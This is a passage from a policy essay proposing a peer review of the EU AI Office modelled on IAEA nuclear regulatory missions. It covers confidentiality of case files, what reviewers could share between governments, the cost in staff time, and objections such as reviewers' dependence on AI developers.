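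For the fifth question, a small sample would be enough if the reviewers picked it themselves. Suppose the office had accepted a quarter of developers' claims without checking them. The chance that a random sample of ten would include at least one of these is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

If the office chose the ten, the figure would mean nothing.

The office had announced no evaluation, order or fine by early December 2026, so a team arriving then could have learned little from its past decisions. The reviewers could fill part of this gap with an exercise that tests the Commission's power to take urgent measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can use this power if there appears to be a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. The reviewers could describe an invented emergency on a Friday afternoon and watch whom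 the staff had to call before they could act.

### Access to case files

The team must read files containing developers' secrets to answer most of these questions. The AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows it to share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it. Ofcom would presumably count as a regulatory authority. AISI and CAISI probably would not, since neither has regulatory powers, so the network's own institutes may not be eligible to receive the files.

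An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to regulators. The distinction matters for peer review because showing a document to twenty people under a legal duty of secrecy can do much less damage to a company than publishing it online, although they can still leak it.

The Commission's rules for its own cases contain a workable model. A developer that faces a fine receives versions of the documents with other people's secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the full file, sometimes only on the Commission's premises, but may not show it to the developer. Any of them who joins the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation must report it. The Commission could let foreign reviewers read files on its premises under similar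 terms, but it would need a new legal basis because the present rules cover only the developer's side.

The reviewers would most need the Commission's internal documents, which developers have no right to see. An email from a commissioner's adviser asking for a delay contains no source code, but it could be enough to answer the first question in the table. The rule limits what developers can demand and does not itself stop the Commission from showing such documents to reviewers. The Commission would have to agree to show them in the terms of the mission, before anyone knew what they contained.

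Old files could be incomplete because the Act requires authorities to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. This is good for security, but a reviewer who arrives three years later might find a decision without the test results it was based on. The office should at least keep a record of its reasoning and the checks it made.

### What could pass between governments

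The reviewers' own governments would want to know what they had learned. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers a way to sort that information. The paper covers what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the network. For each kind of useful information, Thurnherr considers whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. The institutes should share the information by default if the answer to both is no, and decide case by case if the answers are unclear. If the answer is a clear yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though perhaps share it with a trusted ally.

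The last column below applies this scheme to the hypothetical mission:

| Information | Thurnherr's advice | Rule for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| How an institute is run, standards for testing and risk, definitions of an incident | Share by default | Reviewers may tell anyone |
| Test results published or shared after a model's release, detailed test methods, risk forecasts | Case by case | Reviewers may read them, and governments get a summary |
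| Test results before release, detailed reports of security breaches at developers | Withhold from the network | Reviewers see the dates and the office's decisions, with technical details removed |
| Weights, private training data, secret algorithms | Withhold from the network | Nobody on the team sees them |

Most of what a review of independence would publish belongs in the first row. Other governments could learn that the AI Office lacks its own budget, or that a commissioner's staff held up a case for four months, without learning how a model works, though the review would have to withhold which weakness in a developer's security the case was about. A report on the office's technical competence would be harder to share, because readers cannot judge a test without knowing something about it.

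Thurnherr warns that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares too much, especially if it cannot compel them. This applies less to the AI Office, which can demand documents, and Thurnherr expects good relations with companies to matter less as institutes gain such powers. Leaks remain a danger, however, and the United States could refuse to let the office see a restricted model unless the office agrees to keep the information secret from other countries.

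A reviewer might also discover a danger to their own country. A Japanese official, for example, might read that a model on sale in Japan helps with attacks on water systems, and that the office has told nobody. If the official had promised secrecy, they would have to break that promise or leave Japan unwarned. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange information and spread warnings across borders, so the terms of the mission could require the office to warn affected governments within, say, two days of a reviewer's request. The Japanese authorities would then learn of the problem without the reviewer breaking the promise.

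### Findings, publication and follow-up

On the public evidence, the team might recommend that the Commission give the enforcement units their own budget and separate them from the units that promote AI. This recommendation would have to go to the Commission and the EU's legislators, since the office cannot restructure itself. The team might suggest that the office log every contact from outside the case team about an open case. It might also praise the rules on access to models, which let the Commission ask for everything a developer's own employees can use, including weights, and require the developer to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A careful team would wait until the office had used these rules before calling them a good practice.

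The IAEA encourages countries to publish their review reports but does not require it. Britain has done so, and the IAEA (2024) report on its nuclear regulation includes a section on the regulator's independence. The Commission should commit in its invitation to publishing the report by a set deadline, with an exception only for secrets. If it waited to see the findings before deciding, it would be tempted to publish only a favourable report.

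Nuclear follow-ups suggest what would happen to the advice. Between 2018 and 2022, IRRS follow-up teams looked at 669 earlier recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85 percent, according to the IAEA. The rate for individual countries ranged from 50 to 98 percent. The items still open mostly concerned matters such as new laws, money and staff, which a regulator often cannot settle alone. The main recommendations to the AI Office would be of the same kind. The office could close most of its list by improving its paperwork and still have no budget of its own, so the follow-up team should report on the main recommendations separately.

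### The cost in people and time

A mission of 20 experts for 12 days takes

20 × 12 = 240 person-days,

which is within the IAEA's usual range of 12 to 21 experts and 9 to 15 days. If each of the 36 people that Stan counted in the evaluation unit works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 person-days, and the mission equals about 3 percent of that. Counts of the unit vary, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes a figure of over 40 from the Commission, but the result would hardly change.

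The visitors would supply those 240 days, however, so the cost to the office is a different sum. Suppose two of its staff spent nine months on the self-assessment, or 165 working days each, and every visitor took up half a day of someone's time per day of the mission:

(2 × 165) + (240 × 0.5) = 450 person-days.

This is 5.7 percent of the unit's working year, or just under 2 percent a year if a mission came every three years. An office that has to question OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time would notice the loss, particularly because the two people who know its work best would probably do the self-assessment. But the time lost is too small to be a good reason for refusing.

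The network could also supply its share of the staff time. France should probably not judge the office, since it is an EU member state and the home of Mistral. The other eight members would each provide 30 person-days on average, plus time for reading. Kenya might struggle to spare anyone, so richer members could pay for a Kenyan reviewer.

Time is a more serious problem than money. The three versions of Mythos that Anthropic released between April and September 2026 came 63 and 84 days apart. At that average pace, about 10 to 15 versions would appear during the two to three years' notice for a nuclear mission. Another 10 to 20 would appear before the follow-up, which the IAEA suggests holding two to four years after the first visit. About 50 would appear in the ten years that EU law allows between reviews of a nuclear regulator. These figures come from a single developer in an unusually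 busy year, and some of the versions were small updates, but even at half that pace, several versions would appear between each step of the nuclear timetable and the next.

A regulator's budget, appointments and habits usually change more slowly than AI models do, so a review does not have to keep up with every model. But they can also change suddenly, as they did at the American nuclear regulator in 2025. The network could therefore add short visits after certain events, such as the dismissal of the regulator's head, a new law or a serious incident that the regulator missed. Four reviewers for three days would take 12 person-days, so 20 visits would take as much reviewer time as one full mission. The host should agree to the list of events in advance, because otherwise it could refuse a visit when other countries most wanted one.

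### Objections to the mission

Some reviewers would depend on the companies that the AI Office regulates. AISI needs Anthropic's goodwill to test the next version of Mythos, so its staff might not want to sign a report that called the office too gentle with Anthropic. It would help that the team also includes nuclear inspectors and budget experts, who need nothing from AI developers, and that the whole team would sign the report, which makes it harder to blame one institute. But these measures would not fully protect the technical findings, because the team would rely on its testers for them. A tester who disagreed with the majority should be able to add a dissent.

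National rivalry would also complicate the choice of team. An American reviewer from CAISI would work for the Commerce Department, which promotes American companies, and might read files on investigations into OpenAI. If the team had no Americans, the US government could dismiss its report as praise from Europe's allies. One solution would be to invite someone from the American aviation or nuclear regulator and keep that person away from cases about American developers.

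Friendly reviewers may be a greater danger than hostile ones, judging by the polite verdict on Japan in 2007. Nuclear reviewers know that their own regulators can expect a similar visit one day, which gives both sides a reason to be kind. The first AI mission would have less of this problem, because most AI institutes have no enforcement work for the AI Office to examine in return. They should still accept reviews of their testing and their freedom to publish. The IAEA has itself accepted a review of the small regulator that oversees its own use of radiation. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* reports that the reviewers asked the agency to consider formalising arrangements to protect that regulator's independence.

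The United States could not stop the Commission from hosting a mission, but it could decline to host one itself, and its decisions affect more users of frontier models than the EU's do. Without an invitation, a team could still study American laws, budgets and court rulings from abroad. It could have noticed the changes at the nuclear regulator this way, but it could not have learned why the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Mythos in June, because the reasons are in internal papers. This objection is the hardest to answer. Reviewing willing regulators first would answer it only partly, by producing a published standard against which American legislators could compare their own bills.

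A favourable report could also give false comfort. The team might find the AI Office independent and competent in the same month that a developer withheld its best model from Europe. The report should therefore assess the office's access to models separately from its independence, and state how many frontier models had appeared since the last visit, how many of them the office had tried to examine and how long it had waited for access. If a developer had refused access because of an American export order, hiring more evaluators in Brussels would not help. The team would have to advise the governments on both sides, which could negotiate terms of access before the next model was ready.
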